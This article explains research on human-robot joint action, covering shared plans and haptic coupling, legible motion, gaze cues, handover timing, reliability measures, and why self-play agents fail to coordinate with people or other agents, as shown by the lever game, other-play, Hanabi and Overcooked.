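# Human-AI coordination and robustness in embodied systems: what machine behaviour research says about reliable joint action

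## What joint action, machine behaviour and distribution shift mean

Human-AI coordination is how people and machines fit their actions together when a result depends on both. Some of it happens purely in text or code. Much of it involves embodied systems, which are either machines that sense and act in physical space, such as robots and driverless cars, or agents that do so in a simulation.

A person and a robot carrying a table through a doorway face most of the problems of joint action at once. One of them has to go first, probably backwards, and the table may have to tilt to clear the frame. If the person stops to shift grip and the robot keeps walking, the table's edge hits the person in the ribs. Robots already do this kind of work in the laboratory. *Intent-Aware Whole-Body Coordination for Human–Humanoid Collaborative Transport* (Song, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid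 that carries objects with a person, including through narrow doorways, and infers where the person is heading using only the state of its own joints and balance.

### Joint action, planned and emergent

Psychologists call carrying a table together a joint action, in which two or more agents coordinate what they do in space and time to bring about a shared result. The definition goes back to *Joint action* by Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich (2006). They had people in mind, but it extends fairly easily to machines. They proposed that success depends on sharing representations of the task, predicting what the other will do, and combining the predicted effects of both sets of actions. For example, a carrier who turns left has to predict where the table will end up if the partner goes straight on.

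The result of a joint action does not divide into individual shares. Knoblich, Butterfill and Sebanz (2011), in *Psychological Research on Joint Action*, quote an example from 1939 of two boys who carry a log that neither could move alone; it makes no sense to credit either boy with half the carrying. Similarly, nobody can assess how well a robot helps carry a table without considering who held the other end.

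Knoblich and colleagues distinguish two ways in which such actions are coordinated. In planned coordination, each agent acts on a representation of the outcome and of its own part in reaching it. They write the minimum such a plan can contain as "ME + X", which covers the outcome, the agent's own part, and some awareness that the outcome also needs another agent or force, X. X can stay unspecified. For the person at the door, the plan is roughly "the table goes in the next room, I walk backwards at this end, and something holds up the other end". This minimal requirement is useful here because it lets a robot take part in a planned joint action without anyone first settling whether robots have intentions.

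*CoHuB* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for teams of humanoid robots, includes such a plan in its table-and-doorway task. One joint instruction describes the whole job. Separate instructions tell one robot to open the door and stand clear, another to walk backwards leading the table out, and a third to follow walking forwards. Human plans often also include the partner's task and what the partner can see. For example, a good partner allows for the fact that the carrier walking backwards cannot see the door sill.

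Partners also leave many decisions until they are moving. Yang and Mavrogiannis (2025), in *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, use "joint strategy" to mean a qualitatively distinct way of completing a task, such as passing a pillar on the left. They count two options for each obstacle, so a room with m obstacles allows 2^m strategies. The two carriers must end up following the same one, and they often agree on it only while carrying the object, through how each of them moves it.

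Emergent coordination needs no plan at all. Behaviour couples through perception, because two agents pick up the same cues and respond in similar ways. Pedestrians who fall into step are an everyday case. Knoblich and colleagues trace it to four sources:

- entrainment, in which rhythms drift into synchrony;
- affordances, the actions that an object makes possible (a long table invites two people to lift it together, though neither could do so alone);
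- the matching of observed movements to one's own repertoire;
- the use of one's own motor system to predict how another's movement will continue.

All four accounts describe human bodies and brains. Researchers need to test whether a person couples in this way with a machine that moves quite differently.

The table adds a physical link, which Vesper, Abramova and colleagues (2017), in *Joint Action*, call haptic coupling. In their example of two people carrying a sofa, each feels the other's pushes through it. Song and colleagues model the person's push as proportional to the difference between the motion the person wants and the robot's actual motion. The push disappears once the robot moves as desired, so the absence of force is ambiguous. It can mean that the person wants the robot to stand still or to keep moving exactly as it is.

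In practice, two people carrying something together rely on both a plan, which settles who goes first, and coupling, which keeps them in step. In Vesper and colleagues' example, two people carrying a sofa reach a closed door. Without discussion, the person nearer the door opens it while the other briefly takes more of the weight. A robot at the far end needs some way to tell when to do the same.

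### Machine behaviour

Even the engineers who built the robot have to observe it to find out what it does at that moment. In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) proposed a field for studying such questions. They argued that scientists should use randomised experiments, observational inference and population statistics to study intelligent machines as a class of actors with their own patterns of behaviour, much as ethologists study animals. One reason is that even when outsiders can read a system's source code, it is often a poor guide to how the system will behave once it interacts with the world and other agents.

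"Machine behaviour" (Rahwan et al., 2019) organises the field around four questions that the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about animals. Researchers could ask the same questions about a table-carrying robot that slows down one step before every door frame.

- *Mechanism.* What produces the slowing here and now? Perhaps the robot's network responds to the outline of the frame in the camera image. The camera's resolution and the motors' responsiveness are part of the answer too, since a mechanism depends on body and surroundings as well as on the algorithm.
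- *Development.* How did this robot acquire the habit? An engineer may have written in a speed limit, the training data may have shown careful carriers, or trial and error may have made collisions costly.
- *Function.* What does slowing do for the people who make, buy or use the robot, so that the habit persists? If customers send back robots that chip the paint, manufacturers will keep the slow ones.
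- *Evolution.* What history lies behind it? The code may descend from a warehouse robot that had to slow down near shelving. Inheritance among machines has its own rules: one software update can give a new habit to every robot of a model at once.

The first two questions concern how a behaviour comes about, and the last two concern why it exists. Rahwan and colleagues judged that computer scientists had made good progress on mechanism and development but had paid less attention to function and evolution.

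Each question applies at three scales. Work on individual machines compares one robot across many doorways, or many robots at one doorway. Work on collectives covers groups of machines, such as a removal crew of robots that jams a corridor even though each robot navigates well alone. Work on hybrid human-machine behaviour, which includes the person and the robot with the table, covers how people shape machines, how machines shape people, and how these effects feed back on each other.

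Because of the loop, nobody can work out the outcome of a mixed group by studying people and machines separately. In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) identify three sources of difference between mixed and all-human groups. First, machines act differently from people, which changes the outcome even if nobody notices them. Second, people treat machines differently from other people, and machines interact with one another. Third, the presence of machines can alter how people act towards each other. In a removal crew with one robot, for example, two human colleagues might stop calling out warnings to each other because the robot never answers.

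Benchmarks, the standard tasks and scores engineers use to compare systems, capture little of this behaviour. Rahwan and colleagues do not dismiss benchmarks, which give builders something to aim for. But a robot that completes 95 of 100 carries might do so by leading or following, and by waiting for its partner or shoving. Its score might also depend on people having learned to work around it, and would then reflect their skill as much as the machine's.

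Describing machines as actors may draw attention away from the data that formed them and the companies that sell them. Rahwan and colleagues accept that no behaviour is separable from the data behind it, but argue that researchers still need to find out how behaviour varies when the inputs change. They compare the machine to a dog, whose owner is responsible if it bites a passer-by, though it is still useful to know when dogs bite. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, draw a related distinction between what a machine observably does and the intentions that people read into it. For example, a person who observes a robot pausing at a door may interpret the pause as politeness, and that interpretation may well change how the person behaves next.

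### Policy, shared reward and distribution shift

A robot's policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that determines what it does next from what it observes. In some robots the policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Developers often train a policy by trial and error, using a reward, which is a number that rises when the task goes well. In a cooperative task both partners receive the same reward. If they are carrying a table into the next room, for example, each might receive a point when it arrives undamaged and a deduction for every knock.

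*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formal version for two players. It consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a rule for how each state and pair of actions leads to the next state, a shared reward, a distribution of starting states, and a time limit. J(π, ρ, m) is the expected total reward when a robot with policy π works with a partner who follows policy ρ in environment m. Training searches for a π that makes J large. The shared reward is an optimistic modelling assumption, because a real person at the other end of the table has other concerns, such as a sore back or the paintwork, and doesn't receive the reward.

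J has three arguments, and the developer controls only the first. During training, the policy encounters a range of partners and environments, each with some frequency. Distribution shift is any difference between those conditions and the ones the system encounters in use. Its two forms are partner shift, a change in ρ such as new habits, skills or conventions, and environment shift, a change in m such as a new layout, lighting, objects or camera position.

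Partner shift at the doorway can simply mean a weaker partner who sets the table down halfway. Cases that involve conventions are more awkward. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, such as "the robot always goes through first", and it works only if both partners follow it. Self-play, in which developers train an agent by pairing it with copies of itself, readily produces conventions that no outsider knows. Conventions can concern timing as well as roles. Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026), in *When Will You Hand It Over?*, point out that partners in a handover must agree on when the object changes hands as well as where, and that people start when they are ready. A robot that expects the lift to begin at a fixed moment will pull on a table that its partner has not yet gripped.

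In environment shift, the robot's surroundings or sensors change while the partner's behaviour stays the same. For example, the robot and the same person may now be at a glass door, in a dim hallway, or working after a technician has remounted the camera a few centimetres lower. The policy misplaces the edge of the door frame, and the robot turns late. The person did not cause the error and can do little to help.

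Changes in a partner's behaviour and changes in what the robot sees are harder to separate in practice than in theory. A new partner acts differently and also changes what the robot sees. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes the problem as a shift in trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that a pair passes through. Partners who adapted to each other in training visit only some of the possible situations, and a stranger leads the robot into others. For example, a much taller partner tilts the table to an angle that never came up before, so the camera view is unfamiliar even though the room is the same. The surroundings can also change how a familiar partner behaves, as when a tight doorway makes them hesitate, regrip and walk in a way the robot has not met.

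When the partner and the environment both change at once, the robot has a harder time working out why something went wrong. If the table stops moving, the partner may have stopped or a leg may have caught on the door frame. The robot should wait in the first case, but back up and tilt the table in the second. It could rule out the first cause if it knew the partner, or the second if it knew the doorway. The loss from changing both, J(π, ρ, m) − J(π, ρ′, m′), therefore need not equal the sum of the losses from changing each alone, and separate tests of each change can miss it. Zhang and colleagues call the double change "socio-situational shift". Their formal environments differ only in the starting state, which covers a new layout but not a dirty lens or a heavier table, so environment shift has a broader meaning here.

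### Reliability

J is an average, which isn't enough for a person deciding whether to pick up the other end of the table. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards institute is now revising, takes its definitions of reliability and robustness from an international standard. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions, while robustness means maintaining the level of performance as circumstances vary. A robot can be reliable in one flat with one owner but not robust, because its performance drops when the flat or the person changes.

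The stated period matters because small chances of failure accumulate. If a robot has a 99% chance of clearing each doorway, and each attempt is independent, it has only about a 37% chance of clearing a hundred in a row.

The pattern of failures also matters. If one robot always clears nine of ten doorways and never clears the tenth, while another clears each doorway nine times in ten, both average 90%. But the first robot's owner can keep it away from the tenth doorway. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) offers a consistency measure that distinguishes the two robots. The measure is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. A task scores 1 if the outcome is always the same and 0 if success and failure are equally likely, so the first robot scores 1 and the second 0.64. A robot that failed at every doorway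 would also score 1, so consistency means little without the success rate.

Consistency is one of four dimensions that Rabanser and colleagues adopt from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering. They wrote about software agents, but the other three dimensions also apply to the doorway example. Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change, predictability is whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail, and safety is how bad its failures are. They leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. A simple count of failures, for example, would treat a robot that stops in the doorway the same as one that drops the table on someone's foot.

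For a joint action, the "stated conditions" have to include the partner. A success rate pooled over fifty people can be high even if the robot fails every time with the two shortest, so those two can't use it to judge how reliable the robot will be for them.

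## How people and robots coordinate movement in real time

When a robot hands someone a mug of coffee, both partners adjust to each other for the couple of seconds the handover takes. Each observes the other, infers what the other is trying to do, predicts when the other will act, acts, and corrects the action as new information arrives. They repeat these steps several times before the mug changes hands, and an error at one step usually disrupts the next.

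### The loop and where it breaks

A robot senses its partner through cameras, force sensors and the positions of its own joints. When it hands someone a mug, its arm may block the camera just as the person's fingers close on the handle, so it often has to rely on touch during the most important part of the handover.

The robot has to infer a person's goal from the movements it observes. Someone reaching towards a mug may want the mug or the sugar bowl behind it. To tell the difference, the robot needs a list of plausible goals and a model of how people move towards each. If the sugar bowl is missing from the list, the robot will interpret every reach as a request for coffee and may push a hot mug into the path of the person's arm.

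Even when a robot knows a person's goal, its response always lags behind the person's movement. If sensing, computing and starting the motors take 0.2 seconds, a hand moving at one metre per second travels 20 centimetres in that time. The robot therefore has to aim for where the hand will be.

People also have to predict the robot's timing, and a pause makes that harder. In *Gaze and movement adaptation in response to delayed robotic movement during turn-taking*, Stedtler, Fantasia and colleagues (2025) had 17 people play tic-tac-toe against a humanoid robot. The robot's hand sometimes hovered over the board for 4 seconds in one group and 10 seconds in another, and never hovered in a third. Its eyes never moved, so players could not tell a pause for thought from a fault. The researchers had earlier found that ratings of fluency and likability did not differ significantly with the length of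 the delay, and they suspected that people react in less conscious ways. The groups of five or six people were too small to establish how long a pause people will tolerate.

In a handover, a robot that releases too early drops the object, and one that releases too late leaves the person pulling against it. *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover* (2026) describes a robot that passes packages with two hands and releases them based on how long the person pulls as well as how hard. A pull of about 0.2 seconds does not trigger release, but the same force sustained for about 1.5 seconds does. This protects against accidental bumps but delays release when the person does want the object. In the three conditions tested with people, the median delay between pull and release ranged from 1.7 to 2.35 seconds, and people pulled with a peak force of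 4.1 to 4.7 newtons, roughly the weight of a 450-gram object. That may be acceptable for a parcel but would probably spill a cup of coffee.

The last step, correction, fails when information arrives too late to use. *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (Keenan and Dessing, 2025) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which a robot arm held out a peg that people could pick up only at the right angle. People took longer to reach the peg, and picked it up less often, when the arm rotated it during the second half of the arm's 1.2-second movement than when it rotated throughout the movement or beforehand.

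*Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (2026) blindfolded its 12 participants so that they could not make up for the robot's errors. Someone who can see the robot's grip loosening too soon will grab the object.

### Legibility and predictability

A person can infer a robot's goal from its movement only if the movement gives them enough information. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two properties that engineers had tended to treat as one. Motion is legible if it lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

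The movement people expect from a robot can be slow to reveal its goal. Suppose a robot reaches for one of two cups that stand close together. People expect it to take the shortest path, but for most of its length that path could lead to either cup. A path that first swings out to one side is longer and a little odd, but it reveals the goal almost at once.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give a formula for the observer's inference. They assume that people expect efficient movement, so that a path becomes exponentially less probable as its cost rises. The hand starts at S and has now reached Q. The probability that it is heading for goal G is then

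P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × exp(−C − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G)

Here C is the cost of the path so far, and V_G(Q) and V_G(S) are the lowest possible costs of reaching G from Q and from S. P(G) is how likely G seemed before the hand moved, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. In effect, the observer judges how efficient this movement would be as a way of reaching G, compared with the best way.

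A worked example shows how much a small curve in the hand's path can change the odds between two cups. Cost is path length in centimetres, and the cups are 40 centimetres ahead of the hand, one 5 centimetres left of centre and the other 5 centimetres right. Both cups are equally far from the start and equally likely at first, so most terms cancel. The odds in favour of the right-hand cup are exp(V_left(Q) − V_right(Q)), which depends only on how much closer the hand now is to one cup than to the other.

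| Path to the right-hand cup | Hand position after 10 cm of forward travel | Distance to right cup | Distance to left cup | Probability of right cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1.25 cm right of centre | 30.2 cm | 30.6 cm | 60% |
| Curved | 6 cm right of centre | 30.0 cm | 32.0 cm | 87% |

If the hand goes straight to the cup from that point, the curved path is only 1.4 centimetres longer overall. To find such paths automatically, Dragan and Srinivasa score each movement by the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal, with early moments counting for more. A computer then adjusts the path to raise the score, which produces the exaggeration without anyone programming it in.

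The same formula sets no limit on exaggeration. If the hand swung 30 centimetres to the right, the formula would put the probability at 99.9%, but an onlooker would wonder whether the robot had broken down. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient the path can be. They tested this idea with 320 people online, who watched a dot approach its target with one of seven degrees of exaggeration. As exaggeration increased, legibility improved at first and then levelled off. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident halfway through than those who saw a moderately exaggerated one, and they more often believed that the dot was going for neither target.

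A bigger difficulty is that the robot has to know what its observer considers efficient. In another experiment, with 432 participants, legible reaches led to faster correct guesses overall, though the effect was small. The direct reach matched people's expectations when a dot or a human made it, but not when a two-armed robot did. The researchers asked five more people how they expected the robot to reach and got five different answers, one of which was that it would move one joint at a time. The cost function in the formula therefore depends on the partner, so a curve that is clear to one person may confuse another.

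### Which intention the partner needs to know

People who infer a robot's goal sooner don't necessarily finish the shared task sooner. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people prepared tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person gathered the ingredients that matched its colour. When the cups were close together, legible motion cut the time people took to identify the right one by 33% compared with predictable motion. Total task time did not differ significantly. Some people who had guessed correctly hesitated and looked back at the robot to make sure.

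These participants also tended to rate the legible motion as the one they would have expected. But when 16 online viewers who had no task compared the two motions, about 70% chose the direct reach as the expected one. People seem to revise their expectations to match what helps them, so odd-looking motion may not bother a partner who benefits from it.

A robot meeting a pedestrian head-on in a corridor should signal which side it will pass on rather than its destination, which the pedestrian can already see. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested this with 45 people who repeatedly walked past a robot in a hallway two metres wide. The robot ran five different controllers. One made the destination clear, three made the passing side clear, and one had no signalling component. The two paths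 were already set to clear each other comfortably 1.2 to 1.6 seconds before the closest approach when the robot signalled a side, compared with 0.3 seconds without signalling and 0.1 seconds when it signalled its destination.

The result held for 45 other people who answered questions about a recording while they walked. The two controllers that signalled a side resolved the conflict 1.8 and 2.4 seconds ahead, compared with 0.8 seconds without signalling. These distracted walkers rated all the controllers about the same, even though their movements showed that they responded to the difference.

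Some of the advantage may have come from the robot getting out of the way. It did 18 to 23% of the avoiding when it signalled a side, compared with 14% without signalling and 9% when it signalled its destination. Moving aside early both shows the robot's plan and frees up space, and this experiment can't fully separate these effects.

Legible motion can also show a person what the robot has inferred. In shared control, a person steers while the robot infers the target and helps. If the robot infers the wrong target, the person may fight the controls without knowing why. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) reports that motion showing the robot's inferred target reduced users' effort by 27% in physical tests and 47% in simulation. The smaller reduction in physical tests is a reason for caution about legibility results that come only from simulation.

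### Gaze and reliance

People usually look at an object before they reach for it, so their gaze signals the reach to a partner even earlier than their hand does. In *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action*, Perez-Osorio, Wiese and colleagues (2026) examined how much people rely on this cue when it comes from iCub, a humanoid robot with movable eyes.

In the first experiment, 49 people sorted coloured cubes into two bins. The correct bin depended on which of two striped bars contained more of the cube's colour, and on hard trials the bars differed by no more than four percentage points. Before each choice, iCub turned its head and eyes towards one bin. It indicated the correct bin 80% of the time for one group and 50% of the time, which is chance level, for the other.

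| Errors on hard trials | Robot looked at correct bin | Robot looked at wrong bin |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze right 80% of the time | 16% | 31% |
| Gaze right 50% of the time | 20% | 22% |

People ignored the useless gaze and used the reliable one. On easy trials, where they could see the answer themselves, the robot's gaze made no significant difference to either group. This was sensible but helped them little. On hard trials, the error rate was about 19% for the group with the reliable gaze, weighted by how often the robot was right, and 21% for the group with the useless one. Relying on the robot mostly moved people's mistakes to the trials where it was wrong. The second group's results suggest that people were right about 79% of the time without useful help, so a robot that was right 80% of the time could add little. A robot's cue has to be clearly better than the person's own judgement before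 relying on it helps.

The second experiment tested attention instead of choices. Thirty-nine people heard a request, such as for something to drink, and saw iCub look at either a juice bottle or a bottle of fabric softener. They then had to identify a letter that flashed under one of the bottles. When iCub had looked at the bottle that fitted the request, people identified letters under it in 424 milliseconds, compared with 466 under the other bottle. When iCub had looked at the wrong bottle, its gaze gave no reliable advantage. People thus discount a glance that conflicts with the plan they have in mind. This protects them from being misled by a robot's mistakes, but it could also lead them to ignore a robot's glance at something unexpected when there is a good reason for it.

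### Synchronisation and physical contact

Working with a robot can change where people direct their attention afterwards. In *Collaborating with a robot biases human spatial attention* (Scorza Azzarà, Zonca and colleagues, 2025), 30 people each sawed through a bar of soap with the robot iCub. Person and robot held opposite ends of a steel wire and took turns pulling. The robot's arms yielded to force, so its movement depended on both partners. The participants then watched a screen for dots, sometimes with the robot's hand beside it.

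After sawing together with the robot iCub, people detected dots near its hand about a hundredth of a second faster. People show a similar bias towards their own hands, and towards a human partner's hand after working together. The bias towards iCub's hand did not appear without the collaboration. It was stronger in people whose sawing had moved the robot's hand through a wider range (a correlation of 0.51 among 27 people) and in those who rated the robot as more competent (0.47).

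Scorza Azzarà and colleagues suggest that people incorporate the robot's hand into their body schema, the brain's working model of the body's position and size. The data fit that account, but also a simpler one, in which people stay alert to a hand that has just been pulling against them. The correlations can't show whether vigorous sawing caused the bias, since people who were more engaged from the start may have pulled harder and been more attentive. Either way, the experiment suggests that practice with a robot affects the first step of the loop as well as the later ones.

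Close synchrony does not always help a partner. In another of Keenan and Dessing's experiments, 24 people took a peg from the virtual arm under different timing rules. They started earlier and moved more directly when the robot set off first than when it waited for them and matched its progress to theirs. A robot that follows its partner perfectly gives the partner nothing to anticipate. However, people did about as well when the robot matched both the timing and the place of their reach. That condition always came last, so practice may have helped.

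A partner can change course without breaking synchrony. *The Bodily Appearance of a Virtual Partner Affects the Activity of the Action Observation and Action Monitoring Systems in a Minimally Interactive Task* reports an experiment in which people timed their movements to match a human figure or a pattern of dots. Their average timing error was 106 milliseconds when the partner corrected its path midway and 127 milliseconds when it did not. The correction may have made people pay closer attention.

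### Human cues or machine signals

Engineers disagree about whether robots should imitate the cues that people give each other or use clear signals of their own. Those who favour imitation argue that people have a lifetime of practice reading hands and eyes. Participants didn't have to be taught what iCub's gaze meant, for example. In the sawing study, the attention bias was stronger in people who saw the robot as more human-like. Familiar cues are valuable for a robot that meets strangers all day, because it can't train each of them.

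Several results suggest that human likeness itself helps coordination less than it seems to. Earlier research had found that people respond faster to a robot arm that speeds up and slows down smoothly, as a human arm does. Keenan and Dessing compared this profile with three others, including one in which the arm sped up and slowed down twice on its way. Although that movement is unlike a human's, people positioned their hands about as well for it as for the smooth one, and better than for movement at constant speed. Both profiles slow down just before the handover, which may be what helps. In the synchronisation experiment, a human figure led to better timing than dots only when the partner kept to its course.

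The hallway study more directly separates the effect of a clear signal from the effect of following custom. People preferred to pass on one side, and 69% of all encounters ended that way. One controller chose its side at random, so it broke this custom about half the time. It still resolved conflicts almost a second earlier than the controller that did not signal, although 76% of encounters with the latter followed the custom. People rated the random controller as less competent than the controllers that adapted to them, so an early signal makes passing easier, but a robot still needs to respond to its partner.

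Human-like cues can also mislead people. A person's gaze precedes their actions because they need to see what they are doing. A robot may instead see through a ceiling camera, in which case its eyes indicate its next action only if engineers design them to. In the bottle experiment, iCub's gaze predicted neither where the letter would appear nor which bottle the robot would hand over. People's attention still followed its gaze, whether the gaze fitted the request or the request involved neither bottle. Eyes added to make a robot look friendly could therefore draw attention to the wrong place.

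On this evidence, designers should first make sure that a cue comes early, concerns the decision the partner faces, and matches what the robot then does. A humanlike form probably helps most at a first meeting, before the partner has learned other cues. How much it helps is unclear, because none of these experiments compared a robot's gaze with a light or a projected arrow that gave the same information.

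## Why agents trained with copies of themselves fail with people

Engineers who design a robot's gaze or arm movements have a human observer in mind. An agent that learns by trial and error also develops signals and habits, but they suit the partner it trained with. In self-play, that partner is a copy of itself. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go and poker, but in shared tasks it tends to produce agents that work very well with their own copies and badly with anyone else.

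### Opponents and partners

Self-play starts with a roughly random policy that controls both players. The two copies play a batch of games, and a learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely and the others less likely. Both copies receive the updated policy, and the cycle repeats, often over millions of games. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises the expected reward J(π, π, m), where its only partner is a copy of itself.

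Training an agent against copies of itself works well in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each copy improves as fast as the agent does and exploits its weaknesses. If training converges, it reaches an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. In such a game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. Trained agents only approximate this equilibrium, but a person who plays in a way the agent hasn't encountered will usually still lose, and sooner.

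A person's mistakes can help an agent that competes with them but hurt one that cooperates with them. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate this with two small games in which an agent picks a branch and a person then picks an outcome. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and takes a branch that should earn it 3, but the person errs and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent takes the branch with the best joint outcome, worth 8, but the person errs and both get 1, the lowest possible score.

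Human error is only part of the trouble, however. Two flawless partners can also fail together if they are flawless in different ways.

### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) show this with a one-move game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, each player scores 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise, they get nothing.

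Suppose a self-play agent begins by pulling each lever 10% of the time. Pulling one of the nine then scores 1 × 0.10 = 0.10 on average, while pulling the tenth scores 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09, so training immediately starts to shift the agent away from the tenth lever. By chance, the agent soon pulls one of the nine, say lever 4, slightly more often than the rest. When it pulls lever 4 12% of the time, each pull of that lever scores 0.12 on average, so it learns to pull lever 4 even more often. Eventually both copies always pull lever 4 and get the maximum score of 1. A second training run with a different random start might settle on lever 7 instead.

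Each training run settles on a convention, although the rules favour none over the others. The problem shows up only in a cross-play test, which pairs agents from separate runs. In a game with nine equivalent levers, where two agents score 1 for choosing the same lever and 0 for choosing different ones, such pairs match one time in nine and average about 0.11. Any particular pair gets the same score every time, so practice would not help unless the agents kept learning.

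Two players who expect to be paired with strangers can do much better by both pulling the tenth lever, which guarantees them 0.9. The other nine levers are interchangeable, so the players have no basis for picking one of them. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, with 30 training runs, self-play agents scored 1 in training but failed with separately trained partners. Self-play agents never choose the 0.9 lever because they train with partners who always match their choice, and with such a partner it scores slightly less than the others.

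Larger tasks allow many more conventions. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, placed four agents in the middle of a small grid with four goals to cover. The agents could divide the goals among themselves in 4! = 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with the partners they had trained with and 77 with unfamiliar partners.

### Other-play and its limits

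Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, trains an agent with relabelled copies of itself. It uses symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the task unchanged, such as swapping levers 4 and 7. Before each training game, the algorithm picks a symmetry at random and applies it to the partner's copy of the policy. The agent learns to maximise the pair's average score across all the symmetries.

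Under other-play, an agent that always pulls lever 4 in the lever game practises with a copy that may pull any of the nine equivalent levers, so it earns only 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever pays a different amount, so no symmetry can swap it with another lever. Other-play agents settle on it because pulling it earns 0.9 in every training game.

Hu and colleagues also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other a limited number of hints. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) counts 5! = 120 ways to swap the colours without changing the game. Self-play agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners but 2.52 in cross-play. In one case, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this to mean "play your second card". Other-play raised the cross-play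 score to 15.32. Training the agents to also predict which of their own cards they could play raised the score to 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. With the other-play agent, they averaged 15.75 points, and the team lost all its lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points, and the team lost all its lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random start, so agreement among similarly trained agents did not carry over to people.

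Other-play's main limit is that someone has to give the algorithm the task's symmetries. These are easy to specify for the colours in a card game but not for a kitchen or a road junction. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that finding a task's symmetries is computationally hard. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) eases the requirement by learning approximate symmetries.

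Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, point out that even a complete list can leave several incompatible best policies. They instead reward agents for keeping their choices random during training, which requires no list. They prove that, in an idealised form of training, a large enough reward for randomness brings every run to the same policy, which treats interchangeable options alike. But that policy can be poor. In the lever game, when agents play almost at random, the tenth lever is worth 0.09 a pull and each of the others 0.10, so agents trained this way would pass over the tenth lever too.

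Other-play also ignores labels, which people rely on. If someone painted a large red arrow above lever 4, two strangers would probably both pull that lever. But labels help only if both partners interpret them the same way, and *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often do not. In one of the paper's games, an agent sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light to tell its partner which it is. A correct guess scores 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The agent can instead give up 5 points to let the partner see the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 read it as "dog" and called that the natural convention.

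### Overcooked and the first test with people

Carroll and colleagues wanted a task that looked more like shared physical work, so they built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks move around a small kitchen drawn on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and take it to a serving counter. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points, and a standard game lasts 400 steps. The cooks cannot talk and can block each other's way.

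The five kitchens pose different problems. Cramped Room is so tight that the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others. Coordination Ring is a loop that the cooks have to travel without meeting head-on. Forced Coordination separates the cooks, so neither can make a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a central counter is more efficient than carrying them around it.

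The researchers compared six agents:

| Agent | How it chose its actions |
|---|---|
| Self-play | Learned by trial and error with a copy of itself |
| Population-trained | Learned with a changing group of three agents |
| Joint planner | Computed a near-optimal plan for both cooks and recomputed it after every step |
| Imitator | Copied recorded human play |
| Human-aware learner | Learned by trial and error with the imitator as its partner |
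| Human-aware planner | Planned around the moves it predicted from the imitator |

The researchers recorded between 12 and 17 games per kitchen in which two people cooked together, split the recordings into two sets, and trained a separate model on each. One model was the imitator, and the other was the human proxy, which stood in for a person in the tests. None of the six agents had played with the proxy before the tests.

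When paired with the proxy, the self-play and population-trained agents scored far below what they achieved with partners of their own type, and struggled to match even the imitator. The human-aware learner did much better, coming closer to the score of a reference agent that had trained with the proxy itself. That reference score is roughly the best possible with such an imperfect partner.

Results for the planners, which ran in only two kitchens, were more mixed. The joint planner did very well when paired with itself but badly with the proxy, largely because it planned for a partner that moved with perfect efficiency. Planning with an exact model of the proxy fixed this. But the human-aware planner, which had only the imitator as a model of its partner, often got stuck in a loop with the proxy for the rest of the game. A slightly wrong model of the partner hurt the planner more than it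 hurt the learner.

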